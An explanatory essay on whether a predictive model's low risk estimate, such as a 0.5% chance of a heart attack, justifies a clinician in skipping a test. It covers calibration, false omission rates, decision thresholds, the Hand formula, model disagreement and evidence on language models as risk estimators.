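# AI probability estimates as a justification for not acting

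## What it means to excuse an omission with a model's estimate

Predictive models estimate, for example, how likely it is that a patient has a disease or that a violent partner will attack again. A low figure can lead the person who receives it to decide against a test, a referral or a protective measure. If harm follows, that person can cite the figure as an excuse. An *omission* here is a decision not to take an available step. A *low estimate* is a model's output that an outcome is unlikely for a given person, whether expressed as a percentage, a score or the label "low risk". Most of the evidence on such excuses comes from medicine. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes algorithms as gaining power over decisions such as whether to order a diagnostic test.

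In a hypothetical but realistic case, a patient comes to an emergency department with chest pain, and a model estimates a 0.5% probability of a heart attack. After reading the estimate, the doctor sends the patient home without ordering a blood test for heart damage. The patient has a heart attack the next day. When asked why there was no blood test, the doctor cites the model's estimate.

The missing test was a routine measurement of troponin, a protein that injured heart muscle releases into the blood. The American College of Cardiology's *2021 AHA/ACC Chest Pain Guideline Perspectives* (2021) lists repeated troponin measurement as the preferred way to look for heart injury in acute chest pain. *Appropriateness of Cardiovascular Imaging in the Initial Assessment* (Vijayakumar and Shah, 2022) includes a blood draw among the first steps of any such evaluation, along with the patient's history,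 a physical examination, a chest X-ray and, within ten minutes, an electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity).

Still, judging by the 0.5% figure alone, the doctor seems to be within the profession's tolerance. Chest pain and related symptoms bring people to US emergency departments more than six million times a year, and fewer than 5% of these patients turn out to have an acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks. Under the US guideline, a patient is low risk when the chance of death or a major cardiac event within 30 days is below 1%, and may need no further urgent cardiac testing. In a survey of 1,029 emergency clinicians that Vijayakumar and Shah cite, 41% accepted a risk below 1% in patients they send home, and 56.8% accepted a risk of 0.5% or less.

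The difficulty is that doctors usually arrive at such figures with the help of a blood test. The HEART score, a common checklist for chest pain, covers history, ECG, age, risk factors and troponin. Patients who score three or lower, and whose repeated troponin results stay in the normal range, have a 30-day event rate of about 0.4%. That is the risk that remains after the blood test, whereas the doctor in the chest-pain case used a similar figure to justify skipping it. Without the test, there is much less reason to believe the 0.5% figure, though if it is correct, the patient is no worse off for the way the doctor obtained it.

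### Four questions behind the excuse

"The model gave 0.5%" is a compact defence, and it runs together several claims that can come apart:

- Was the number right for people like this patient?
- Was it low enough to justify not acting?
- Did the doctor rely on it reasonably?
- Did the people behind the model produce it in good faith?

The heart attack is weak evidence that the estimate was wrong. If 0.5% is right, about one in 200 patients with that estimate will have a heart attack, and this patient may be the one. Testing the figure requires the outcomes of many patients with similar estimates, and someone has to decide which patients count as similar. An 80-year-old woman with chest pain and a pacemaker could be grouped with other chest-pain patients, women, old people or people with pacemakers, and an estimate can be accurate for one of these groups and inaccurate for another. Hospital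 records may not help either, because outcome data often exist only for patients who were tested or treated, a problem known as *selective labels*.

A correct estimate can also be too high to justify not acting. A troponin test costs little and a missed heart attack can kill, so the probability above which testing is worthwhile (the *action threshold*) may be below 0.5%.

The law judges whether a doctor's reliance was reasonable by the *standard of care*, the conduct it expects of a reasonably careful professional in the circumstances. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose restatements of US law many courts consult, revised its account of that standard for medicine. According to *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025), the revision defines reasonable care as the skill and knowledge that count as competent among similar clinicians in comparable circumstances, and juries may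 sometimes override customary practice that falls short. Many courts will still give prevailing practice great weight, which makes the omission harder for the doctor to defend here because the customary work-up includes the blood test.

What the doctor could have known about the number also matters. The American Medical Association, the largest US physicians' group, has pointed to systems that make a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and Bettelheim noted that the physician may have no way to verify those inputs. So a doctor can be careful and still rely on a wrong number, or be careless and get a right one by luck, for example by applying a model to a kind of patient on whom nobody has tested it.

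Good faith concerns the developers, hospitals and insurers who choose how a model works and what it displays. In *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, Chan (2026) analysed what he calls algorithmic defensive design, in which developers shape both the medical recommendation and the record on which their liability depends. A probability tuned with a future lawsuit in mind is weaker evidence about the patient, even when the doctor who reads it is sincere.

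### Where the number comes from

Three kinds of system can produce an estimate of 0.5%. The figure looks the same whichever one produced it, but the systems differ in how far anyone can check it.

Statistical risk scores apply a fixed formula to facts about the patient. The TIMI score, for example, adds up points for seven facts, including an age of 65 or over, aspirin use in the past week and a positive blood marker. Newer scores use machine learning to fit a more complicated formula. CoDE-ACS, for instance, combines troponin with age, sex, other illnesses and the hours since symptoms began, and returns a heart-attack probability from 0 to 100. According to *From Electrocardiography to the Catheterization Laboratory*, it placed 61% of emergency patients in its low-probability group, and 99.6% of those patients were not having a heart attack. *First-line risk stratification with machine learning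 models facilitates rapid triage* describes a Taiwanese model that uses demographic facts and 23 routine laboratory tests. It placed 48.3% of patients in its low-risk group and was right about 98.8% of them. These are strong results, but both models need a blood draw, and CoDE-ACS needs troponin, the test that the doctor left out.

Image classifiers learn from large collections of labelled scans or recordings. Hospitals use them widely in radiology. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) gives the examples of finding a brain bleed or a lung cancer on a CT scan. The same technique works on an ECG, which is available before any blood result, so an ECG classifier is the most realistic source for the 0.5% in the chest-pain case.

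Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also give a probability when asked, but they may not use a fixed formula to produce it. In *ChatGPT provides inconsistent risk-stratification of patients with atraumatic chest pain*, Heston and Lewis (2024) had ChatGPT-4 score 10,000 simulated patients on the TIMI items and another 10,000 on the HEART items, five times each. Its scores correlated closely with the actual TIMI and HEART scores (0.898 and 0.928, respectively) but differed from them in 45% and 48% of cases.

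Newer models still have this problem. Heston and Hwang (2026), in *Agreement Between a Large Language Model and the Revised Geneva Score*, tested Claude Opus 4.8 on a points score for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. When asked to weight the score's components, the model returned exactly the published points all 20 times. The researchers then asked it, without naming the score, to classify all 384 possible patient profiles as low, intermediate or high risk. The score rates 217 of them as high risk. When the prompt listed every finding as present or absent, the model classified 24.2% of those 217 as low risk. When the prompt listed only the findings that were present and added that all others were absent, the share fell to 1.4%. Between identical runs, 23% to 27% of profiles changed category. The patients were simulated and had no outcomes, so the study measured disagreement with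 the score and cannot show which answers were wrong. Even so, a "low risk" label is hard to rely on when a different description of the same patient could have changed it.

Other tests suggest that models underestimate risk. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, 10 of 11 language models underestimated the risk in simulated patients more often than they overestimated it. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models rank words for probability, such as "unlikely", in much the same order as people do, but assign them miscalibrated numbers.

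One remedy is to leave the arithmetic to ordinary software. In *Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores*, language models extracted the facts from clinical reports and such software computed the score. The pipeline's typical error was 0.89, compared with 5.81 for language models working alone and 1.34 for the treating physicians. A percentage in a chatbot's reply may be a score calculated with a formula, which an expert can check afterwards, or a number the model generated without one.

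### Calibration, discrimination and base rates

*Calibration* is how closely a model's estimates match how often the outcome occurs among the cases given each estimate. If a model is well calibrated, about 5 in every 1,000 patients with an estimate of 0.5% have a heart attack. *Discrimination* is how well a model ranks people who have the condition above those who do not. It is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often just AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen person with the condition gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen person without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

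A model can have either property without the other. Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, used a tool built on a language model to predict which patients would die in hospital. Its ranking was excellent, with an AUROC of 0.926, but its probabilities were far too high, averaging 31.2% when 2.6% of the patients died. The researchers then corrected the probabilities with a two-parameter adjustment fitted to local patients whose outcomes they knew. This reduced the average gap between predicted and observed rates from 0.286 to 0.007. The AUROC stayed the same because the adjustment shifted every estimate without changing their order. Errors that understated the danger would leave the AUROC just as high, so a high AUROC doesn't support the figure of 0.5%.

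A model can also fail in the opposite way, by assigning every patient the *base rate*, the share of the population that has the condition. Its estimates are then perfectly calibrated, but they don't show which patients are more likely to have the condition.

When a model sorts people into "flagged" and "not flagged", four further measures apply. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags, and *specificity* is the share of people without it whom the model leaves unflagged. The *false omission rate* is the share of the model's negative results that are wrong, and the *false discovery rate* is the share of its positive results that are wrong. For excusing an omission, the false omission rate is the natural figure to quote, since it gives the risk among people whom the model cleared. It depends heavily on the base rate. With sensitivity *Se*, specificity *Sp*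 and base rate *b*:

false omission rate = (1 − *Se*) × *b* / [(1 − *Se*) × *b* + *Sp* × (1 − *b*)]

Suppose a tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and a hospital applies it to 10,000 people.

| | Base rate 5% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 500 | 2,000 |
| of whom flagged | 450 | 1,800 |
| of whom missed | 50 | 200 |
| People without the condition | 9,500 | 8,000 |
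| of whom correctly cleared | 8,550 | 7,200 |
| All negative results | 8,600 | 7,400 |
| False omission rate | 50 / 8,600 = 0.6% | 200 / 7,400 = 2.7% |
| Share of sick people missed | 10% | 10% |

The tool is the same in both columns and misses 10% of sick people, but a negative result leaves a 0.6% risk of illness in one hospital and 2.7% in the other. (The false discovery rate moves the opposite way, from 68% to 31%.) After a missed case in the first hospital, the doctor could say that the tool is wrong about fewer than 1 in 100 of the people it clears, the patient's lawyer could say that it misses 10% of the sick, and both would be right. A low false omission rate may only mean that the condition is rare. If 0.5% of people have a condition, printing "low risk" on every chart gives a false omission rate of 0.5% and a sensitivity of zero.

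*External validation of an artificial intelligence–based ECG algorithm for the early diagnosis* (Champetier, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case close to the chest-pain example. It tested AiTiA MI, a Korean model that estimates the probability of a heart attack from an ECG alone, on 12,630 emergency patients in two European cohorts. Experts diagnosed each patient from the full medical records and found that 19% of one cohort and 18% of the other had had a heart attack. An estimate below 2% is the model's cut-off for ruling out a heart attack. Among patients below that cut-off, 23 of 706 (3.3%) in one cohort and 34 of 1,437 (2.4%) in the other had had one. These groups include estimates from near zero up to 2%, so they don't directly test an estimate of 0.5%, but in both groups the observed rate was higher than any patient's estimate.

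Sensitivity at this cut-off was about 97.5%, well above the 90% in the worked example, yet the false omission rates were still close to the 2.7% in the example's second column. This is because specificity was low. The model cleared only 17% and 23% of the patients without a heart attack in the two cohorts, so its few misses were divided by a small number of negative results. The researchers also tried lower cut-offs, but none brought both sensitivity and the share of correct negative results above 99%. The model did better on severe cases. Among heart attacks with the classic ECG pattern that calls for immediate treatment, it missed none in one cohort and three in the other.

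The troponin test ranked patients better than the model meant to replace it, with AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.93 compared with 0.78 and 0.84 for the model. In Korea the model had reached 0.91. Champetier and colleagues trace part of the drop to the mix of patients. Heart attacks caused by a mismatch between the heart's oxygen supply and demand, rather than by a sudden blockage in an artery, made up about a fifth of the European cases and a twentieth of the Korean ones, and they account for 32 of the model's 57 misses. Women were 36% of the patients but 56% of those the model wrongly cleared, although its AUROC was similar for both sexes. The researchers advise caution about that difference because there were only 57 misses. If it holds up, a low estimate would be a weaker excuse for skipping the test when the patient is a woman.

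## When a low probability is a good reason not to act

Whether 0.5% is low enough to justify skipping the troponin test depends on how bad it would be to run the test unnecessarily and how bad it would be to skip it when it was needed, neither of which the model's estimate includes.

### The action threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the patient has the condition, *N* the cost of a needless action and *M* the cost of a missed case. Acting is a mistake only when the condition is absent, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *N*. Not acting is a mistake only when the condition is present, so its expected cost is *p* × *M*. Acting is the better choice when *p* × *M* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *N*, which rearranges to:

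*p* > *N* / (*N* + *M*)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to emergency referrals. The threshold is 1 in 11, or about 9%, if a missed emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, and 10 in 11 if the unnecessary referral is ten times as bad.

The formula can also be used to infer a ratio from a decision. A doctor who declines to act at a probability of 0.5% behaves as if a missed case were at most 199 times as bad as a needless action. At 0.1%, the limit is 999 times. When the needless action is a blood test and the missed case is a heart attack, many people would put the ratio above 199, and doctors often seem to as well. Weinstock, Pallaci and colleagues (2021), in *Most Clinicians Are Still Not Comfortable Sending Chest Pain Patients Home*, found clinicians reluctant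 to discharge these patients even when the risk of a major cardiac event within 30 days was very low. They may consider a missed case far worse than a needless action, but they may also fear blame, which harms the doctor rather than the patient.

### When a test is worth doing

The formula assumes that acting solves the problem, but a blood test doesn't treat the patient. It helps only if the result changes what the doctor does next. Decision theorists call the expected benefit of that change the *value of information*. If the doctor would send the patient home even after a positive result, the test has no value for that decision, however likely a heart attack is.

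*The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) turns this idea into two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the *testing threshold*, the doctor neither tests nor treats. Above the *test-treatment threshold*, the doctor treats without testing. Between the two, the doctor tests before deciding whether to treat.

An omitted test is justified below the testing threshold. Let *G* be the gain from treating someone who has the condition, *H* the harm of pursuing a false alarm and *T* the cost of the test itself. With sensitivity *Se* and specificity *Sp*, testing is better than doing nothing when:

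*p* × *Se* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × (1 − *Sp*) × *H* + *T*

The left side is the gain for the sick people whom the test finds. The right side is the harm to healthy people whom it wrongly flags, plus the cost of testing. Solving for *p* gives:

testing threshold = [(1 − *Sp*) × *H* + *T*] / [(1 − *Sp*) × *H* + *Se* × *G*]

If a test were free and had no false alarms, everyone should get it, however unlikely they are to have the condition. Real tests are worth doing only when the condition is likely enough, partly because most alarms are false when the condition is rare. If a patient has a 0.5% chance of having the condition and the test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, a positive result raises that chance only to 4.3%. The test is useful if 4.3% is high enough to justify the next step.

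This formula can make not acting look more reasonable than it is. Mungan points out in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that the formula treats every test as positive or negative, although many tests, such as troponin, return a number. The best cut-off for that number depends on how likely the disease was before the test. With low-risk patients, for instance, a doctor could require a higher reading before acting and so pursue fewer false alarms. Ignoring this flexibility undervalues the test and leads to too little testing.

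The formula also needs care when a model predicts an event rather than a disease. According to *The threshold model revisited*, the classic version double-counts outcomes when they are part of the definition of the disease. If a model predicts the 30-day risk of death or a major cardiac event, for example, the same death could count once in the probability and again in the estimated harm.

### The Hand formula and the chest-pain case

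US negligence law makes a similar comparison. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose from a Manhattan pier and drifted against a tanker. The tanker's propeller made a hole in the barge's hull, and the barge sank with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had been away for 21 hours, since the previous afternoon.

In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, Judge Learned Hand (1947) wrote that a barge owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (*P*), the gravity of the resulting injury (*L*) and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). Under the Hand formula, as it became known, an owner who omits a precaution is liable if *B* < *PL*. The decision required only that an attendant be on board during daylight working hours in a busy wartime harbour, unless he had an excuse for being away. The court left open whether custom should settle the matter at night.

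The formula's break-even probability is *B*/*L*, because the owner bears the burden whether or not the barge breaks loose. If the loss is ten times the burden, the break-even probability is 1 in 10. The action threshold is 1 in 11, because it includes the burden only when acting was unnecessary. At low probabilities the difference is negligible.

Hand distinguished between the losses the attendant could and could not have prevented. The attendant could not have stopped the barge from breaking loose, because the men who adjusted its ropes would have ignored any protest from him. But he could have found the leak and called two nearby tugs, whose pumps could have kept the barge afloat. The court therefore left the barge's owner to bear a third of the damage from the sinking.

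The same distinction matters for a heart attack. Some patients die or suffer lasting damage however quickly they get treatment, and a test can't avert that harm. Suppose that a heart attack does $1 million of harm on average, of which prompt treatment would avert $200,000. The blood test and the wait for its result cost $100 per patient, and each false alarm costs $2,000 in further investigation. The test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. These figures are illustrative, and they give the following totals for 10,000 patients:

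| | Probability 0.5% | Probability 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks | 50 | 10 |
| of which the test finds | 45 | 9 |
| Harm averted | $9.0 million | $1.8 million |
| Cost of testing | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |
| False alarms | 995 | 999 |
| Cost of false alarms | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |
| Total burden | $3.0 million | $3.0 million |

At a probability of 0.5%, the test averts three times as much harm as it causes, so the doctor should have ordered it even if the model's estimate was right. At 0.1%, the test causes more harm than it averts, and skipping it is justified. The testing threshold on these figures is 0.17%, or about 1 in 600.

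At a probability of 0.1%, counting the full $1 million for each heart attack found would make the benefit appear to be $9 million, and the test would wrongly seem worthwhile. The answer also depends heavily on the inputs. If prompt treatment averted $400,000 of harm instead of $200,000, the threshold would fall to 0.08%, and the test would be worthwhile at 0.1%. It would also be worthwhile if the model's estimate should have been 0.2% instead of 0.1%.

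### Who sets the cost ratio, and what to tell the patient

Someone has to choose these costs. Yamin and colleagues argue that no single weighting is correct for everyone, since a crowded city emergency department, a remote clinic and an anxious parent at midnight may reasonably want different trade-offs. (Language models that give triage advice also have implicit cost ratios, which vary between models.)

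Everyone who might set the ratio has a stake in it. An insurer that pays for tests saves money if the threshold is high. A doctor who fears a lawsuit may prefer a low one, because someone else usually pays for the extra tests. A patient with full insurance has little reason to consider the price. It helps to choose the ratio before anyone knows which patients it will affect. Hospital protocols for stroke, sepsis and acute cardiac events already do something similar, deliberately accepting false alarms to miss fewer emergencies. Yamin and colleagues suggest that a hospital's clinicians state the ratio they want, then use a sample of reviewed local cases to find the cut-off that best achieves it.

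A doctor who followed such a rule has a better excuse than one who chose the costs after the heart attack, but the excuse may still fail in court. In *Helling v. Carey*, the Washington Supreme Court required a cheap eye test that ophthalmologists did not customarily give to younger patients. Jurors may also dislike a defendant who puts a price on injury.

The weight the table gives to prompt treatment can also suit most patients but be wrong for a particular one. A patient who valued prompt treatment twice as highly as the table assumes would want the test at a probability of 0.1%. The doctor can't know this without asking, which is a reason to tell patients about small risks. But chest pain has many rare causes, and listing them all would take up time and alarm patients for little benefit.

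The Hand formula supports a compromise, which is to tell the patient about the risk. Telling the patient is also a precaution, but a minute of explanation is a smaller burden than a blood test and its false alarms, so a risk too small to test for routinely can still be worth mentioning. At one in a million, hardly any patient would choose differently after hearing the number. But when the estimate is close to the threshold, a doctor whose patient declined the test has a much stronger excuse than one who never mentioned it.

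### One patient, several probabilities

The value of *p* depends on the group in which the modeller places the patient, as with the 80-year-old woman with a pacemaker, although the calculation so far has treated it as a fact about the patient. Philosophers call this dependence the *reference class problem*. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) traces it to John Venn, who described it in 1866.

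The base rate depends on which patients are counted. EB Medicine's *Chest Pain* gives a rate of acute coronary syndrome of 13% to 25% among emergency visits for chest pain, compared with under 5% when the count also includes visits for related symptoms.

Using more information about the patient doesn't remove the problem. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, note that a group of people who match the patient in every known respect would be too small to give a reliable frequency, so the modeller has to leave something out. *On Individual Risk* (2014) treats the frequency among people "like Sam" as useful information about Sam, but points out that this frequency depends on which background variables are chosen.

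Stern illustrates the problem with six patients, three of whom will have an event such as a heart attack. A predictive method divides them into a high-risk group of three, two of whom have the event, and a low-risk group of three, one of whom does. Nine different methods could do this, all with the same calibration and discrimination. Each patient who has the event is in the low-risk group under three of the nine methods. If a doctor used one of those three and sent the patient home, the method's overall record would still be as good as that of the six that put the patient in the high-risk group.

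The same thing happens with real models. Stern describes a comparison of two models that predicted deaths in intensive care for 11,320 patients. The models had similar calibration and discrimination, and on average their estimates differed by only one percentage point, but for 19.8% of patients they differed by more than 20 points. One model used 12 risk factors and the other 13, but they shared only three.

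Philosophers disagree about how serious this problem is. Alan Hájek argued that basically every interpretation of probability has some version of it, as *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) explains. In his view, even if there is a correct reference class, it would still be hard to know which one it is. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that this is not really a problem, because one can choose a prediction method that is calibrated on the groups of interest. On that view, a court can check whether anyone had tested the model on patients like the one the doctor sent home, though people can still disagree about which patients count as similar.

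### Equally accurate models that disagree

Models can also give a patient different predictions when they use the same facts. This is called *predictive multiplicity* when the models are similarly accurate. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) measured it for ovarian cancer in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*. They devised 594 ways to build a model from the same six predictors, varying the algorithm, the definitions of some measurements, the handling of missing data and the hospital whose patients were used for training. They trained each version once on each of 100 random samples, which produced 59,400 models, and applied them all to the same 100 patients.

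When each model had 10,000 training patients, the average AUROC was 0.93, but the middle 95% of the estimates for a single patient spanned 39 percentage points on average. At a threshold of 10%, which is common for ovarian tumours, an average of 11% of the models disagreed with the majority about what to do. With only 400 training patients, the figure was 12%, so more data hardly helped. When the researchers kept the design fixed and varied only the random sample of 10,000 patients, the span fell to 4 points and the disagreement to 1%. So most of the disagreement came from design choices and differences between hospitals, which a doctor looking at one model's output cannot see.

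These models varied in quality, with AUROCs from 0.83 to 0.98. The condition was also common, with 37% of the tumours malignant, and estimates for a rare condition would vary less in absolute terms. Still, a small difference matters when the threshold is low, as in the chest-pain example, where 0.1% and 0.2% lead to opposite decisions.

Some disagreement between models is due to error. *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models* (2020) compared 19 techniques for predicting cardiovascular disease in 3.6 million English patients. The techniques had similar overall accuracy, but 57.8% of the patients whose risk was above 7.5% according to QRISK3, an established risk score, would have fallen below 7.5% with another model. Some models assumed that patients whose follow-up ended early had stayed healthy. This made their estimates substantially too low, so anyone who cites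 one of them is relying on a mistake.

The extent of the problem varies by task. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, built 78 similarly accurate models to predict which prisoners in Catalonia would reoffend. On average, two of the models agreed on 91% of prisoners, and they disagreed mostly about people close to the cut-off. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained groups of medical-image classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. The share of cases on which the classifiers disagreed ranged from 1.2% for one group of blood-cell models to 50% for one group of breast-ultrasound models.

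Calibrating AI raters on local patients can reduce how much they disagree. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, created 880 automated raters by combining 11 language models with different prompts and scoring methods. Among raters with an AUROC of at least 0.70, two chosen at random gave different depression screening results for 40% of participants. Resetting each rater's cut-off using 40 participants with known questionnaire scores reduced this to 20%.

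A doctor who ignores the model still has to estimate whether the patient's risk is high enough to justify a test, and that estimate also depends on which past patients seem similar. Barreñada and colleagues argue that a model can be worth using if it improves decisions across a population, even when its estimates for individuals are very uncertain. They add that doctors should consider this uncertainty when they discuss risks with patients.

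If several models are equally credible, the decision should depend on the average of their estimates. Suppose nine models give 0.1% and a tenth gives 1%. The average is 0.19%, which is above the 0.17% threshold in the chest-pain example, so the test is worth doing even though nine of the ten estimates are below the threshold. A doctor or hospital that knows about the tenth model can't justify skipping the test by citing one of the other nine.

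Disagreement between models can also show how to improve them. Roth and colleagues propose finding a large group to which one model gives much higher estimates than another, then measuring how often the outcome occurs in that group. The measured rate can't match both models' estimates, so at least one model needs correcting. Correcting that model and repeating the process eventually brings the two into agreement for almost everyone, although the estimates they agree on may still be wrong.

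The method needs outcome data, so it can be unusable when nobody tests the patients whom one of the models rates as low risk (the selective labels problem).

For the few people about whom the models still disagree, Roth and colleagues suggest either closer examination by experts or the benefit of the doubt. Singh and Castillo recommend giving each prisoner the lowest of the available risk scores, because an overestimate harms the prisoner. An underestimate harms a patient who misses a test because of it, so the same reasoning favours using the highest score for patients.

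### Many justified omissions

Suppose a model correctly gives a 0.1% probability of a heart attack to each of one million patients who come to US emergency departments with chest pain in a year, and their doctors all skip the test. About 1,000 of these patients will have a heart attack, and the test would have found about 900 of them. If the cases are independent, the standard deviation is about 32, so the number of heart attacks will almost certainly be between 900 and 1,100.

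Given the costs in the table, each of the million decisions not to test was justified, because testing everyone would have cost $300 million and averted only $180 million of harm. A doctor with a single patient can say that a heart attack was very unlikely, but a hospital system that applies the rule to a million patients cannot call the harm unforeseeable. It knows roughly how many patients will come to harm because of the rule, even though it doesn't know which ones.

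The system could also afford to compensate the 900 patients whom the test would have found. Paying each of them $200,000 would use $180 million of the $300 million saved. If compensation cost more than the savings, skipping the tests would not have been justified on these costs. However, the calculation is the same whether or not anyone pays, and without compensation the patients bear the harm while others keep the savings.

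The total is also sensitive to errors that many decisions share. Suppose the model gives all one million patients a risk of 0.1%, but 100,000 of them belong to a group whose risk is really 0.3%. The expected number of heart attacks rises from 1,000 to 1,200, and the test would have been worthwhile for everyone in that group. Doctors who all rely on the model will miss the same group, whereas if they judged independently, some would overestimate a patient's risk and others would underestimate it.

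## How often low estimates are wrong: calibration studies

Doctors are unlikely to notice a shared error of this kind in their own patients, because 997 of every 1,000 people with a true risk of 0.3% don't have a heart attack. Researchers look for such errors in calibration studies by counting outcomes among many cases with similar estimates.

### Measuring calibration

Most studies start with a *reliability curve*. Researchers sort the cases into bins by estimate (0–10%, 10–20% and so on). For each bin, they plot how often the outcome occurred against the average estimate. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the points lie on a diagonal line. Points above the line mean that the outcome occurred more often than estimated, which is the dangerous error for anyone who relies on a low estimate.

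The *expected calibration error* (ECE) condenses the curve into one number. It is the average gap between estimate and outcome, with each bin weighted by its share of the cases:

ECE = sum over all bins of (share of cases in the bin) × |average estimate − observed rate|

An ECE of 0.03 means an average gap of 3 percentage points. When a model chooses between several options, studies usually apply the formula to the probability of the option it chose.

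The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between each estimate *p* and the outcome *y*, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *y*)²

Lower scores are better. The score also improves when a model separates people who have the condition from people who don't, so it measures more than calibration.

Both measures can look excellent while the low estimates are badly wrong. Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients an estimate of 0.1% and another 1,000 an estimate of 3.9%:

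| | Estimate 0.1% | Estimate 3.9% | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Cases the model predicts | 1 | 39 | 40 |
| Actual cases | 10 | 30 | 40 |

If the bins are ten percentage points wide, all 2,000 patients fall into the first one. Their average estimate is 2%, and 2% of them have the condition, so the ECE is zero. Yet the patients with an estimate of 0.1% have a true risk of 1%, ten times higher. The error also has little effect on the Brier score. Correcting the estimate to 1% would improve that group's score only from 0.00998 to 0.00990.

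Narrower bins would reveal the error, but the ECE would still give it little weight, because it measures the absolute gap between estimated and actual risk. An estimate of 0.1% for patients whose risk is 0.3% counts the same as an estimate of 50% for patients whose risk is 50.2%. Only the first error would reverse the decision about the blood test in the chest-pain example, where the threshold is 0.17%.

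A model's overall calibration error can hide errors at particular levels of risk. *Development and Validation of the Hospital Medicine Safety Sepsis Initiative Mortality Model* reports an overall error of 0.0% for a model that predicts deaths from sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When the researchers divided the patients into tenths by risk, the average error was 1.5%. That is small compared with the patients' 30-day death rate of 19.4%, but it would be large for a model whose users act on differences of a fraction of a percent.

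A low expected calibration error (ECE) is weak support for not acting when a patient's estimated probability is low. It would be more useful to know how many patients had estimates that low, and how many of them had the condition.

### How many cases a low estimate needs

Suppose a hospital follows up *n* patients with low estimates and finds that none of them had the condition. Their risk may still be above zero. If the true risk is *p*, the chance of *n* patients in a row without the condition is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

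(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

If a hospital finds no missed cases among *n* patients, the 95% upper bound on the risk is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If the risk were higher than that, the hospital would have found at least one case more than 95% of the time. A single missed case raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

| Claim about the risk | Patients needed with no misses | Patients needed with one miss |
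|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 300 | 470 |
| Under 0.5% | 600 | 950 |
| Under 0.17% (the chest-pain threshold) | 1,800 | 2,800 |
| Under 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 |

Checking even a good model may take more than 3,000 patients. If the true risk is 0.05%, a group of that size will contain at least one case about 78% of the time, and the hospital will then have to follow up more patients before it can claim a risk under 0.1%. Patients also count only if someone finds out what happened to them, which is least likely for those nobody tested.

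Few studies include enough patients with low estimates to test those estimates. The ECG model that Champetier and colleagues tested cleared 706 patients in one cohort and 1,437 in the other. Even if it had missed no cases among them, the rule of three would have supported only the claim that the risk for cleared patients was under 0.42% in the first cohort and under 0.21% in the second. Neither figure is low enough to justify skipping the blood test.

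Small tests of new systems provide much weaker evidence. Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, evaluated a diagnostic tool for African clinics without internet access. The correct diagnosis was among its first three suggestions in all ten test cases, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 72.2% to 100%. A tool that fails in one case in ten would produce the same result about 35% of the time. The researchers call their figures indicative.

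### Good calibration on exams, poor calibration on patients

Much of the newest evidence concerns *decision models*, which return probabilities for a fixed set of options without writing text. One is Jev, made by the company TypeSafe. Lee and colleagues adapted an open model of the same type to medical notes, and used the result, MedJev, to produce their mortality estimates.

MedJev was well calibrated on exam questions but not on hospital patients. On three sets of medical questions, it answered 72.5% to 80.1% correctly, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.028 and 0.063. For hospital patients, its mortality estimates averaged 31.2%, but 2.6% of the patients died, and the ECE was 0.286. The ECE was also high for readmission within 30 days (0.272) and for stays longer than a week (0.191).

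The mortality figures also show that, allowing for rounding, the model overestimated the risk in every bin where it was wrong. The ECE and the gap between the average estimate and the overall rate are both 28.6 percentage points, and the ECE would be larger than the gap if the model had underestimated the risk in any bin.

Good calibration on exams doesn't carry over to predicting patient deaths because the two tasks involve different probabilities. On an exam, the model estimates how likely its chosen answer is to be correct, and the question contains the information needed to work that out. A patient's probability of dying depends partly on how often similar patients die in the same hospital, which a single patient's record doesn't show.

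Exam results can still show whether the same stated probability is equally reliable across models. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) gave 13 decision models 1,273 questions with four options each. Among answers to which the models assigned a probability of at least 90%, Jev got 15 of 877 wrong (1.71%), while Solar Decide Flash got 96 of 752 wrong (12.77%).

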